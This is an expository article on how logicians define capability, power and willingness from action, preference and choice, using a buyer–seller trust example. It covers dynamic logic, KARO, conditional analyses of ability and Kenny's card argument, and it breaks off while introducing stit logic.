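# Defining capability, power and willingness from action, preference and choice

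## The three notions and the logic needed to define them

Capability, power and willingness are concepts in the logic of action, the part of philosophical logic that deals with what agents can do, what they do and what results. An agent has the capability for an action when it is able to perform it, whatever the outcome. It has the power to bring about a result by that action when performing the action would produce the result. It is willing when it is ready to perform the action. Ordinary speech often uses one word for all three ("she can get you a ticket" may refer to her contacts or to her good nature), and philosophers of action have long tried to distinguish them. Computer scientists later took up the problem because, in a multi-agent system, several programs, people or organisations pursue their own goals, and each has to work out which tasks it can safely leave to the others.

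From 2008 on, a group of logicians around Andreas Herzig and Emiliano Lorini, at the computer science institute IRIT in Toulouse, tried to define capability, power and willingness from the simpler concepts of action, preference and choice. This has worked fairly well for capability and power, but willingness has been harder to define.

### A seller who may send a product

In an example from *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, 2008), a buyer, i, wants a product P, and a seller, j, may send it. A few variations on this example show that the three concepts are independent.

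Suppose that P lies packed on j's shelf, that j is in good health and that she has an address for i. She can send it. But the address is out of date, so the parcel would go to a stranger, and since i has not paid, j has no thought of sending anything. She has the capability and neither of the other two. (To send a parcel one needs some address; as Herzig and colleagues point out, it may be a wrong one.)

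Now j has the right address and a reliable postal service, but no P in stock. A parcel she sent to i would reach him, so she has the power to deliver P. She lacks the capability because she has no P to send, and she lacks the willingness because, still unpaid, she would keep P if she had it. Some readers will object that a seller with nothing to send has no power to deliver. The word "power" allows both readings, so a definition has to choose one.

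Finally, suppose i pays. This morning j intends to send P at once, but she does not know that a burst pipe ruined her stock overnight or that the postal workers are on strike. She is willing to send P but cannot, and even if she could, a parcel would not arrive.

In all three cases i does not get the product, but what he should do about it differs. He can correct an address, look for a seller with stock, or pay his bill, and each of these helps in only one of the cases.

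### Where the problem arose

The buyer has to decide whether to trust the seller, and the study of trust brought the three concepts together. In *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification*, the psychologists Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) proposed a definition of trust for multi-agent systems (MAS) as a mental state made up of particular beliefs and goals. Many economists and game theorists had a simpler account, in which trusting somebody meant assigning a high enough probability to his doing what one needs. The economist Oliver Williamson concluded that the word "trust" in this sense adds nothing to talk of risk and that economists should stop using it.

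Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, accepted the inference and rejected the premise. A probability of this kind, they argued, rests on beliefs about the other agent's competence and willingness and about the circumstances, and two equal probabilities can call for different conduct if they rest on different beliefs. Their own measure of trust makes the point easy to see. They multiply how strongly i believes that j has the opportunity, how strongly i believes that j has the ability, and how strongly i believes that j will actually do it. Take two sellers, with made-up values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 for one and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 for the other. Both products come to 0.405. Yet a bonus for prompt delivery might win over the reluctant seller and would do nothing for the incompetent one. (The multiplication assumes that the three beliefs are independent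 of one another, which is doubtful: people seldom intend what they take to be beyond them.)

The version of the analysis that the logicians took over has four conditions. Agent i trusts agent j with an action α, as a means to a result φ, exactly when all four are met:

1. φ is one of i's goals.
2. i believes j to be capable of α.
3. i believes that α gives j the power to bring about φ.
4. i believes that α is what j intends.

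Trust is therefore a four-place relation between a truster i, a trustee j, an action and a goal. A relation between i and j alone is not enough. In *A minimal logic of trust* (2023), Herzig gives the example that he may trust his physician to treat his flu but not to repair his car. The goal is needed because i trusts j only with actions that matter to i; without it, trust would be no more than foresight.

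The psychologists and the logicians divided these notions differently. In 2000 Castelfranchi and Falcone combined capability and power in a single belief in competence, which covered both j's fitness for the task and her producing the expected result. They treated competence and willingness as internal to the trusted agent, and opportunities and obstacles as external. Herzig and colleagues moved capability to the external side with power and left only intention inside. Bourdon, Feuillade and colleagues made the new division explicit in *Trust in complex actions* (2010), where capability is a condition on the world, willingness is a condition on the agent's mind, and power links the two. This division suits a logic with one kind of operator for events and another for attitudes, but it fits some abilities badly. To send i a parcel, j needs stock on the shelf, which is a fact about the world,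 but she also needs some belief about i's address, which is a fact about her mind.

The 2008 paper, by Castelfranchi and nine others, starts with trust and reduces it to belief, goal, capability, power and willingness. It notes that belief and goal already had respectable logics, and sets out to refine the other three into action, preference and choice. According to the paper, there is no such thing as "the" logic of capability, any more than "the" logic of belief or of goals. It therefore offers a range of options, often points to definitions in the literature where it might have given exact ones, and leaves a full semantics and axioms for later work. The journal version, *A logic of trust and reputation* (2010), works in a logic of time, action, beliefs and choices. Because the programme is a set of options, one can replace a formula that meets a counterexample and keep the rest. For the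 same reason, one can assess only individual definitions, not the programme as a whole.

### Possible worlds and modal operators

The definitions use modal logic, which is based on possible worlds. A possible world is a way things might be, complete enough that every sentence of the language is either true or false in it. A model consists of a set of worlds, a record of which basic sentences are true in each world, and, for each operator, an accessibility relation that links each world to certain others.

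An operator is a prefix such as "i believes that", written Bel_i. Bel_i φ is true in a world when φ is true in all worlds accessible from it. For belief, the accessible worlds are those that fit everything i believes. If P is in the post in each of them, then i believes that P is in the post. The actual world may not be among them, so i can be wrong. Similarly, Pref_j φ is true when φ is true in all the worlds that j prefers, and the actual world may not be one of them.

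Every operator that means "in all accessible worlds" has a dual that means "in at least one accessible world", formed by putting a negation on each side of the operator. For example, ¬Bel_i ¬φ means that i does not believe φ to be false, so φ is true in at least one accessible world and i thinks φ possible.

To describe action, we treat the worlds as successive states and join them with arrows, each labelled with an action that leads from one state to the next. This structure is called a transition system. Computer scientists developed a logic for such systems, propositional dynamic logic, to reason about programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic*, the central formula, [α]A, means that every execution of the program α from the present state leads to a state where A is true. We can apply this logic to the seller by letting α be the seller's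 action instead of a program.

*Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) divides the logics of action by the sentences they analyse. Some analyse "I bring it about that the computer is on", which mentions only a result. Others, including dynamic logic, analyse "I bring it about that the computer is on by pushing the power button", which also mentions the means. In the seller example, capability attaches to an action (sending), and power to an action together with a result (sending, and i's having P), so the difference between them cannot be stated in a language without names for actions. Herzig and colleagues gave a more practical reason for using dynamic logic in 2008, which was that logicians had already combined it with logics of belief and goals and had done much less of this for the rival logics that mention only results.

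### Normal operators and the systems K, KD and KD45

Any operator □ that means "true in all accessible worlds" obeys two principles. First, if φ is a theorem, so is □φ, because a theorem is true in every world. Second, if □(φ → ψ) and □φ are both true, so is □ψ. Logicians call an operator that obeys both principles "normal".

Normal operators are closed under logical consequence. If φ logically implies ψ, then φ → ψ is a theorem, so □(φ → ψ) is a theorem by the first principle, and □φ implies □ψ by the second. This is harmless for action. For example, if i has P after every possible sending, then somebody has P after every possible sending. It is an idealisation for belief, since real people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. It causes more trouble for preference, because an agent who prefers to do something would also have to prefer everything that doing it entails,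 however unwelcome.

Three systems matter for the definitions:

- K contains ordinary propositional logic and the two principles above, and nothing else.
- KD adds □φ → ¬□¬φ: an agent never believes, or prefers, both a thing and its opposite, because at least one world is always accessible.
- KD45 adds □φ → □□φ and ¬□φ → □¬□φ: an agent who has the attitude believes (or prefers) that it has it, and one who lacks it believes (or prefers) that it lacks it.

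Herzig and colleagues used the logic KD45 for belief, a choice on which they saw a large consensus. They also used it for preference, following Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 theory of intention.

### After and Does

The first of the two action operators is After, where After_j:α φ means that φ is true after every possible performance of α by j. Suppose that in state s of a transition system, the seller j has P and the buyer i does not. Two arrows labelled "j sends P" leave s, one to state t, where i has P, and the other to state u, where the parcel has gone missing. If p is the sentence "i has P", then After_j:send p is false in s, because sending can lead to u. Its dual, ¬After_j:send ¬p, is true in s, because sending can also lead to t. If j uses a courier who never loses anything, the arrow to u disappears and After_j:send p becomes true in s.

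In a further state v, j's shelf is empty, so no arrow labelled "j sends P" leaves v. After_j:send p is true in v if p is true in every state that such an arrow reaches from v. There are no such states, so the formula is vacuously true. For the same reason, After_j:send ¬p is true in v, and so is After_j:send ⊥, where ⊥ stands for a sentence that is false everywhere. Using KD instead of K for After would rule out vacuous truth, but then every agent could perform every action in every state, and the language could not describe states like v, where an agent is unable to act.

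After describes what might happen. In state s it leaves open whether j will send anything at all, which is what a buyer wants to know. Herzig and colleagues therefore added a second operator, Does_j:α φ, which means that j is about to do α and that φ will be true afterwards. This operator relies on an idea that goes back to Cohen and Levesque, that a single actual course of events runs through each world. The arrows for After branch, but Does follows only that actual course. If two agents act at the same moment, there is still only one next state, so whatever is true after one action is true after the other.

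One principle ties the operators together:

Does_j:α φ → ¬After_j:α ¬φ

In words, if j is about to do α and φ will be true afterwards, then φ is true after at least one possible performance of α by j, because the actual outcome is one of the possible outcomes. If φ is a trivial truth, the principle reduces to "whatever j is about to do, j can do", which Herzig and colleagues call "do implies can" in their 2018 survey. The converse fails, as it should, because many sellers could send P but do not.

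The principle also lets us infer the result of an actual action from the results of its possible performances. Suppose that j is about to send P and that After_j:send p is true. If i did not have P after the actual sending, Does_j:send ¬p would be true. By the principle, some possible sending would then leave p false, which After_j:send p rules out. So i will have P. If the buyer knows that the seller is about to send the product and that any sending would succeed, he knows that he will get it.

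 (In symbols: with ¬p in the place of φ, the principle leads from Does_j:send ¬p to ¬After_j:send p, the flat denial of the supposition.)

The principle does not imply that an agent who can and is willing to perform an action does perform it. Herzig and colleagues write that intention and capability together entail that the agent will perform the action, or at least attempt it. This entailment needs its own axiom, because After, Does and Pref as they stand do not guarantee it. In some models, j is able to send P and is about to send it in every world she prefers, but in the actual world she is about to do something else.

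### What a good definition has to achieve

With this equipment one can write down many candidate definitions, and the seller's case supplies the tests for them.

Defining capability and willingness in terms of each other would be circular. Suppose we say that j can send P if she would send it when willing, and that she is willing if she would send it when able. Each definition relies on the other, so neither notion has been defined. A sceptic may object that After is circular too, since its reading contains the words "possible performance" and whoever draws the arrows must already know what j can do. The objection has some force, because the arrows do not explain why an empty shelf prevents sending. But they provide one structure from which capability, power and actual conduct can all be determined, and Herzig and colleagues claimed only that their basic concepts are more primitive and better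 understood than trust.

The definitions must allow an agent to have either capability or willingness without the other. If "j is willing to send P" meant "j is about to send P", then by "do implies can" every willing seller would be capable, and the seller with the burst pipe, who fully intends to send P, would count as unwilling. If capability required a motive, every refusal would count as an inability.

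Together, the two should help i predict whether j will act, so that i can decide whether to pay in advance. Willingness therefore can't just mean liking the thought of an action, since a seller may like the thought of prompt delivery and never deliver. It also can't be so strong that it guarantees the action by itself, because i could then ignore the state of j's stock.

Lastly, the definitions must not let a vacuous truth settle any case. If power were just the truth of After_j:send p, the seller with the empty shelf would have the power both to get P to i by sending it and to keep P from i by sending it, because After_j:send p is true for every p when j cannot send P. Requiring capability as part of power would prevent this, but it would also rule out power without capability, as when the route to the buyer works and only the product is missing. Definitions of willingness that use "whenever"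 run a similar risk. If a condition never holds, a seller who will never part with P still counts as ready to send it whenever that condition holds.

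## Defining capability to perform an action

Capability has the shortest definition of the three concepts. In 2008 Herzig and colleagues proposed that an agent j is capable of an action α just when

Cap(j, α) = ¬After_j:α ⊥

Since ⊥ is false in every state, After_j:α ⊥ can only be true vacuously, when no performance of α by j is possible. Its negation means that at least one is possible. The definition thus uses vacuous truth, a potential problem for other definitions, to test for incapacity.

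In a transition system, j is capable of sending P in a state if at least one arrow labelled "j sends P" leaves that state. In state s, P is on the shelf and two such arrows leave, either of which is enough to make the seller capable. In state w, she has only an out-of-date address, so the single arrow leads to a state where a stranger has P. She is still capable, because capability doesn't depend on where the arrow goes. In state v, the shelf is empty and no such arrow leaves, so she is not capable. Capability doesn't depend on her motives either, so a seller who is still unpaid and has no thought of sending anything is as capable as one who is about to go to the post office.

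### Health, address and stock

The definition depends on where the arrows are, and somebody has to decide that. For lasting capability, Herzig and colleagues used a conditional version:

Henceforth (E → ¬After_j:α ⊥)

In words, from now on j is capable of α whenever E is true. E is the executability precondition of α, a term from artificial intelligence research on reasoning about actions. E gives the conditions under which j can physically perform α. For sending P, the examples were that j is not sick and that she knows some address for i. We can add that she has P in stock.

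These three facts give eight combinations, and j can send P in only one of them. In the other seven, After_j:send ⊥ is true, whether she has the flu, has lost the address or has sold out. A buyer would respond differently to each problem. He might wait a week for her to recover, he could email her his address at once, and he should go elsewhere if she no longer stocks P. The model still contains these details, because E lists them separately, but they are missing from the concept of capability and so from the belief about capability that forms part of i's trust.

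This hardly matters for a single purchase, because i needs every condition to hold and one formula covers them all. It matters more if he wants to know whether to come back next month, since skill and experience will probably still be there, whereas stock varies.

### Ability and opportunity in KARO

The KARO framework (knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities) separates an agent's ability to act from its opportunity to do so. It grew out of *A Logic of Capabilities* (1993), in which the Dutch computer scientists van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer set out a language for knowledge, actions and abilities. The main presentation of KARO is *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*, by van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer. Following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, that paper treats ability as a complex of physical, mental and moral capacities inside the agent. An agent has the opportunity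 to act when circumstances make the action possible, which often means only that there are no obstacles.

KARO has three basic operators:

- K_j φ: j knows that φ.
- ⟨do_j(α)⟩φ: j has the opportunity to perform α, and φ will be true as a result.
- A_j α: j has the ability to perform α.

Two further notions are defined from them:

PracPoss_j(α, φ) = A_j α ∧ ⟨do_j(α)⟩φ

Can_j(α, φ) = K_j PracPoss_j(α, φ)

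An agent j has the practical possibility of bringing about φ by doing α when she has the ability and opportunity to do α, and doing α would result in φ. She "can" bring about φ by doing α when she also knows that she has this practical possibility. The predicate Cannot means that she knows she lacks it.

Written with After, ⟨do_j(α)⟩φ is ¬After_j:α ¬φ, which becomes ¬After_j:α ⊥ when φ is trivially true. The 2008 paper therefore defines capability with the formula that expresses opportunity in KARO. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a later survey that Herzig co-wrote, restates KARO and uses the formula for opportunity, defining the opportunity to do an action as the existence of a successor state.

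The two frameworks disagree about when to draw an arrow. On the 2008 definition, an arrow for sending leaves a state only if nothing at all prevents j from sending, illness included. In KARO, an arrow leaves the state if the circumstances allow the action, and a separate function assigns each agent, action and state a 1 or a 0 for ability. Assuming that j has an address, the seller comes out as follows:

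| Seller's situation | Capability (2008) | Ability (KARO) | Opportunity (KARO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, P in stock | yes | yes | yes |
| Well, shelf empty | no | yes | no |
| Ill in bed, P in stock | no | no | yes |
| Ill in bed, shelf empty | no | no | no |

Knowledge of the address is harder to classify. It seems to belong to j's mental capacities, and so to her ability, but one could also express it with the knowledge operator and not include it in ability.

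KARO also describes well the seller whose stock was ruined overnight by a burst pipe. She has the ability to send P but not the opportunity, so she has no practical possibility of sending it. Can is false because one can only know what is true, so she does not know that she has this possibility. Cannot is also false, because she has not yet seen the damage and does not know that she lacks it. A seller with a forgotten P at the back of a cupboard has the practical possibility of sending it, but Can is false of her. As van Linder and colleagues point out, one may not expect an agent to act on a possibility she is unaware of.

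The drawback is that KARO takes ability as given, in a table of ones and zeros, instead of defining it. This meets only half the goal of deriving capability from action, because opportunity reduces to arrows and ability does not. Meyer and colleagues mention that a second set of arrows could replace the table, but the modeller would have to specify those too.

A table also covers only simple actions, and van Linder and colleagues had trouble extending it to sequences. An agent should have the ability to do α and then β if she has the ability to do α now and will have the ability to do β afterwards. But what if she has no opportunity to do α, so that there is no "afterwards"? Their example is a caged lion, which is perfectly able to eat a zebra and never gets the chance. One rule, which they call optimistic, uses the box:

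A_j(α; β) ↔ A_j α ∧ After_j:α A_j β

The lion cannot get at a zebra, so the After formula is vacuously true and the lion counts as having the ability to eat a zebra and then fly to the moon. The pessimistic rule replaces After with its dual, which requires an opportunity to do α. Under this rule, the lion lacks even the ability to eat a zebra and then do nothing. The rule also makes the ability to complete a repeated action ("while there are orders left, pack and send one") imply the opportunity to complete it, so ability and opportunity are no longer fully distinct for such actions.

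This did not worry them much, since the odd results arise only when an opportunity is missing, and practical possibility requires the opportunity too. The lion has no practical possibility of eating a zebra and then doing anything else. This is a fair defence of practical possibility, but ability by itself, the notion that KARO added, still gives odd results in exactly the cases where ability and opportunity differ.

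### Lucky success

Suppose the action is "hit the bullseye" and j has never played darts. Her dart could land in the bullseye, so it is possible for her to perform the action. An arrow therefore leaves the present state, and j is capable of hitting the bullseye. This permissive definition caused no problem in the seller's case, but here it gives a novice the same capability as a champion.

Kenny used darts to illustrate a stricter notion of ability, on which I am able to do something if I usually succeed when I try under normal conditions. Herzig and colleagues say in their 2018 survey that logicians have not yet formalised this notion satisfactorily. Part of the difficulty is that success is not evidence of ability in Kenny's sense. If a novice is about to hit the bullseye, then by "do implies can" she is capable of hitting it. Keeping Kenny's notion would mean giving up both that principle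 and the definition.

The principle has some appeal, however. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, imagines a terrible player who hits the bullseye by a fluke and then argues that, since he hit it on that throw, he was able to hit it on that throw. The inference is hard to resist. But Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, note that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" has a prominent reading on which it entails that he lifted it. On that reading, the player's "I was able to" partly reports his success, and it tells us little about what we should have said about his ability before the throw.

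A truster has to decide before the agent acts. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, describe a game of darts in which Jo needs a bullseye to win. Her small daughter Susie, who hardly ever hits the board and has never got a dart to stick, begs to take the turn, saying "I can hit the bullseye on this throw." Nobody should accept this as clearly true, though she certainly might hit it.

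Counting only normal performances would not save the definition, because a restriction that excluded the lucky throw would also exclude some things a person can do. Susie speaks English and can say "The world is everything that is the case", the opening of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, but it would be at least as abnormal for a small child to say this as to hit a bullseye.

Three other repairs look more promising.

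We could name only basic actions, allowing "throw a dart" but not "hit the bullseye". Both the novice and the champion then count as capable of throwing, as they should, and hitting the bullseye becomes a result, to be dealt with under power. Herzig and colleagues suggest identifying the simplest named actions with the basic actions in an agent's repertoire, and add that how finely to divide them depends on the application. Raising an arm may be basic in a model of voting, while a choreographer might break it up into smaller movements. This approach leaves the formula unchanged, but it gives the novice and the champion the same capability, so we need a later definition to distinguish them.

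Requiring that every possible throw of j's would hit the bullseye is too strict a test of whether she can hit it. It excludes the novice, but also the champion, who sometimes misses. Mandelkern and his co-authors also object that this kind of definition gives the wrong meaning to "cannot but". "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" means that she can't refrain from eating one. If "can refrain" meant that she refrains in all the relevant possibilities, "cannot refrain" would mean only that she eats a cookie in at least one of them, which is far too weak to express a compulsion.

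KARO requires reliability without this result because van Linder and colleagues stipulate that an agent with the ability to do something can do it whenever the opportunity arises, and that each simple action has at most one outcome in a given state. The modeller enters a 0 for the novice and a 1 for the champion. *A Decidable Dynamic Logic for Agents with Motivational Attitudes*, by Schmidt and Tishkovsky, allows outcomes to vary but still specifies ability separately, with the rule that an agent is able to do "α or β" just when she is able to do α or able to do β. A novice who is able to miss is then able to "hit or miss", but it doesn't follow that she is able to hit. This is the right result, but it comes from the separately specified abilities rather than from the transitions between states.

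**Demanding a high success rate** comes closest to Kenny's view. If the champion hits 80 bullseyes in 100 attempts and the novice hits one, any threshold between 1 and 80 per cent separates them. The arrows in a model don't record how often an action succeeds, so the model has to contain something more. Troquard (2021), in *Tracking and managing deemed abilities*, proposes a logic of evidence-based ability. A model in this logic can be a running trace of a multi-agent system, and each state records confirmations and disconfirmations of what an agent is able to bring about.

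A record is useful to a buyer, but a new seller has none, and there is no obvious rule for setting the threshold. A more serious problem is that the record must separate failed attempts from refusals, which a buyer can seldom tell apart. Suppose that j received ten orders and sent five parcels. If she tried to send all ten and failed with five, she is unreliable. If she never tried to send the other five, she may be fully capable, and the rate measures her willingness. An unsent parcel is evidence against her capability only if she tried to send it.

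Naming only basic actions is enough for the seller, because nobody sends a parcel by luck, but an account of surgeons, goalkeepers or darts players must also include something like a success rate. That rate need not be part of the definition of capability. One can keep ¬After_j:α ⊥ as the condition for being capable of throwing, and use the rate to describe how often a throw hits the bullseye, which is a question about results.

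### Capability as what an agent would do if she tried

The conditional analysis in philosophy is a much older way to exclude the novice. It goes back to Hume, and G. E. Moore took it up in 1912. On this analysis, j can do α if and only if she would do α if she chose to or, in more recent versions, if she tried. This defines capability from choice or trying together with a conditional, not from the existence of a possible performance.

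To evaluate the conditional, we look at the possible world that is most like the actual one except that j tries to do α, and check whether she does α there. (If she is actually trying, that world is the actual one.) The seller with a full shelf would send P if she tried, so she can send it, even though she is unpaid and does not intend to try. If the shelf were empty, she would fail if she tried, so she could not send it. The analysis also matches what Mandelkern and colleagues say about Susie. "If she tried to say the sentence, she would" is clearly true, while "if she tried to hit the bullseye, she would" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, and they judge the claims that she can do these things the same way.

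In a 1956 lecture, J. L. Austin objected that the condition is too demanding. In Mandelkern and his co-authors' version, Jones, a skilled golfer, tries an easy shot onto the green and misses. Surely he was able to make the shot. But because he did try, the relevant world is the actual one, in which he fails, so the conditional analysis implies that he was unable to make it. There are also things that people can do only without trying. A healthy person can breathe normally for five minutes, but if he tries to, he will attend to his breathing and disrupt it.

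Keith Lehrer objected in 1968 that the condition is too lax. In Mandelkern and colleagues' version of his example, someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy, but his phobia of red candy is so severe that he could never bring himself to take a piece. He therefore seems unable to take one. Yet in the most similar world where he tries, he presumably doesn't have the phobia and takes a piece, so the conditional is true even though he lacks the ability. The same problem arises with someone in a coma, who is unable to walk but would be awake if he tried. A defender can deny that Larry would succeed, given his phobia, but then the analysis depends on a doubtful judgement about what a phobic person would do in a situation that his phobia rules out.

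Mandelkern and colleagues think the conditional analysis was nearly right. They propose that j can do α if and only if there is some practically available action such that, if j tried to do that action, she would do α. The action she tries need not be α itself. This answers Austin if, say, a gust of wind carried Jones's ball off course and he would have made the shot by aiming to the right of a certain tree. Aiming there was available to him, so he was able to make the shot. The breather can breathe normally because he can try to work on a paper, and he would breathe normally while doing so. Larry cannot take the candy if taking it is not among his available actions.

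Whether an agent is able to do α now depends on which actions are available. Roughly, an action is available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing α or of not doing α, which usually requires her to know that it is one. They support this requirement with an example from Timothy Williamson. Lizzie may press one of a hundred buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize, and she doesn't know which. She can press any button she likes, including the winning one, but it would be odd to say that she is able to win the prize. Pressing button seven is available as a way of pressing button seven, but not as a way of winning. They do not offer a strict rule for availability, and hold that it varies with the conversational context.

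Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, replies that the new analysis does not escape the objection from Larry's case, and finds two further problems. It is easy to see why the objection persists. If taking the candy is unavailable because Larry *cannot* bring himself to try, then the definition of "can" relies on another "can". If it is unavailable only because we don't take the possibility of his trying seriously, then his ability depends on what we are willing to consider. This might be acceptable in an account of how English speakers use "can", but it is much less attractive in a definition that a program must apply to a seller. The program would first need a list of what is available to her, and that list already contains much of the answer to what she can do.

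### Keeping capability apart from willingness

The simple conditional analysis keeps capability and willingness independent. The unpaid seller is capable but unwilling, and the seller with the burst pipe is willing but incapable. The analysis also makes conduct easy to predict, since "j would do α if she tried" and "j tries" together imply that j does α.

Repairing the analysis to deal with Larry means that capability is no longer independent of willingness. If j is capable only of what she could bring herself to try, then capability requires at least the possibility of willingness, and a seller who could not be persuaded to part with P at any price is incapable of sending it. An example from Mandelkern et al. goes further. John declines an invitation to dinner: "I'm not able to go; I'm going to a movie." Nothing prevents him from going to dinner, and he has no obligation to see the movie.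 Mandelkern et al. nevertheless think that what he says can be true, because his decision against dinner removes it from the list of available actions. When his friend answers that of course he is able, he need only skip the movie, the list expands and she is right too. People may well talk this way, but on this reading a decision not to act removes the capability to act, and a buyer could no longer tell a refusal from an inability.

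The logicians in Toulouse avoided this by defining capability first, as executability, without mentioning choice or trying. They then link capability to trying through a separate principle, which Herzig and colleagues call "can and attempts implies does": if an agent intends to attempt α, and α is feasible, then α will take place. This turns Moore's proposed meaning of "can" into a law connecting two notions that can be defined separately.

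Larry is still a difficulty for them, but a different one. If executability means physical possibility, he is capable of taking the candy, since his arm works and the bowl is in reach. His phobia then has to count as unwillingness. In KARO, where ability includes mental capacities, he lacks the ability. There is no logical reason to prefer either classification, but the difference matters to someone who relies on Larry, because the bonus that persuades a reluctant seller will never get him to take the candy.

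## Defining power to bring about a result

A seller who has only an out-of-date address for her buyer can still send the product P. What she lacks is the power to get it to him. In 2008 Herzig and colleagues defined power, like capability, with the operator After:

Power(j, α, φ) = After_j:α φ

In words, j has the power to bring about φ by doing α if φ is true after every possible performance of α by j. A seller whose parcels sometimes go missing therefore does not have the power to deliver P by sending it, but she gains it if she switches to a courier who never loses anything. For lasting power, Herzig and colleagues again used a conditional version:

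Henceforth (F → After_j:α φ)

Here F is the effect precondition, the condition under which doing α results in φ. Their examples for sending P were that j's beliefs about i's address are correct and that the postal services are not on strike.

Requiring α to guarantee φ is demanding. Couriers occasionally lose parcels, so strictly speaking no seller has the power to deliver anything. A darts champion sometimes misses, so she has no more power to hit the bullseye by throwing than a novice does. Herzig and colleagues mention a more elaborate version, in which it is enough that doing α raises the probability of φ, but leave it aside for simplicity. Under that version, the champion would have the power, but so would the novice, because throwing raises her chance of a bullseye too. To distinguish the two players, a definition would again need a threshold, this time for how probable φ must be after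 α.

### Agents who cannot act and have every power

The example of the seller with the empty shelf shows a worse defect in the definition. The seller cannot send P, so After_j:send ⊥ is true. Let φ be any sentence.

1. A falsehood implies everything, so ⊥ → φ is a theorem.
2. After is a normal operator, so After_j:send (⊥ → φ) is a theorem too.
3. From this and After_j:send ⊥, it follows that After_j:send φ.

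The definition thus gives her every power, even the power to end the postal strike by sending P. A fire in her warehouse even adds to her powers, because it removes arrows from the transition system, and with fewer outcomes to check, more After formulas are true.

The definition also gives the wrong result for lack of power. It implies that j lacks the power to bring about φ by α only if some possible performance of α leaves φ false, so only an agent who can do α can lack the power. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) objects more generally that logicians of group agency have treated inability only as negated ability, although it matters in its own right. For instance, a voting rule is strategy-proof because every voter is unable to profit from misrepresenting her preferences. Under the 2008 formula, a voter who cannot misrepresent her preferences at all would have the power to profit by doing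 so.

We can repair the definition by adding capability:

Power(j, α, φ) = ¬After_j:α ⊥ ∧ After_j:α φ

At least one arrow for α must now leave the present state, and every such arrow must lead to φ. No agent can have the power to bring about both φ and ¬φ by the same action, because After_j:α φ and After_j:α ¬φ together imply After_j:α ⊥. *Know-How*, a text on the design of multi-agent systems, uses the same two conditions for single actions: the agent performs the action in at least one possible course of events, and the result occurs in every course of events in which he performs it. KARO did not need a separate clause because each of its simple actions has at most one outcome in a given state, so if some performance of α leads to φ, all of them do.

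The drawback of the repair is that a seller with a reliable courier and no stock no longer has the power to deliver P. The conditional version can express what was right about saying she had that power. The claim "From now on, whenever the address is right and the post is running, i has P after every possible sending" covers next week as well as today, and she may have stock next week. It is informative as long as she can send in some of the states it covers.

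Inside the definition of trust, the defect never did any harm. There, i must believe that j is capable of α and also believe that j has the power to achieve φ by α:

Bel_i ¬After_j:α ⊥ ∧ Bel_i After_j:α φ

Since belief is a normal operator, this is equivalent to believing the conjunction of the two, which means believing that j has power in the repaired sense. Switching definitions therefore doesn't change whom i trusts. But the original power formula gives wrong results when used on its own. If i searches a directory for every seller with the power to deliver P by sending it, the original formula includes everyone who has sold out.

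### Kenny's cards

Often i only wants to know whether j can get the product to him, not how. We can drop the action from the definition by requiring that there be some action by which j has the power to bring about φ. This makes the repair essential. Under the original formula, a seller who could not perform some action, such as flying, would count as having the power to bring about anything, because flying would count as a way of doing it.

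A more direct approach would treat "j can bring about φ" as a kind of possibility and write it as ◇φ, meaning that φ is true in at least one accessible world. Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, asked whether abilities obey the same logical rules as possibility. His best-known argument that they do not uses a pack of cards. I can pick a card that is red or black on request, but I can't pick a red one on request, or a black one.

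No diamond can fit these three judgements, because every diamond obeys the following law:

◇(red ∨ black) → (◇red ∨ ◇black)

If the card is red or black in some accessible world, then it is red in that world or black in that world, so at least one of the two diamond formulas on the right is true. The argument doesn't depend on which worlds are accessible, so the law would still hold if we restricted them to worlds with normal conditions, or to worlds where the agent has all her actual skills.

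Treating "can" as a box gives the right result for the cards, because the card is red or black in all accessible worlds, but it is neither red in all of them nor black in all of them. However, if two statements each hold in all accessible worlds, so does their conjunction. If j can send her only P to i and can send it to another buyer k, a box would therefore imply that she can send it to both, which is impossible with only one P. So "can" is neither a diamond nor a box.

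Some philosophers would disagree with Kenny's judgements. Suppose I draw a red card. If success shows ability, I was able to draw a red card, and if the card had been black, I would have been able to draw a black one. Either way, I would have had one of the two abilities that Kenny denied. Mandelkern writes that the literature seems deadlocked on whether a fluke shows ability. The deadlock matters little to someone who must rely on me. If you will lose your money unless I draw a red card, it doesn't reassure you that I will have been able to draw one if I happen to do so.

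The philosopher Mark Brown found a way to analyse "can" with possible worlds and still accept Kenny's judgements. On his account, an agent can bring about φ if it has an option all of whose possible outcomes satisfy φ. Suppose that a machine shuffles a pack of cards and deals one when I press a button. Every outcome of pressing the button satisfies "the card is red or black", but some outcomes are red cards and others are black, so pressing it guarantees neither colour. My other option, walking away, produces no card. I can therefore get a card that is red or black, but I can't ensure that it is red, or ensure that it is black.

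Brown's reading also gives the right result for the seller. She has one option that guarantees P to i and another that guarantees it to k, but none that guarantees it to both. The repaired definition of power becomes Brown's reading when we no longer name the action, because capability requires that the option exist and After requires that the result hold in all its outcomes.

### Stit logic, Coalition Logic and alternating-time temporal logic

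Three widely used logics of agency follow this pattern. In stit logic (for "seeing to it that"), which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began in 1988, time is a tree of moments, and a history is a complete path through the tree. At each moment, j's options divide the histories that pass through it into groups. (Stit logicians call the options "choices", a word that also names an attitude.) By taking an option, j narrows the future to one group of histories, and the other agents and chance settle the rest. The formula [j cstit: φ], named after Brian Chellas, is true when φ is true on every history in the option j is taking. ◇φ is true when φ is true on at least one history through the present moment, and Xφ when φ is true at the next moment. Then

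◇[j cstit: Xφ]

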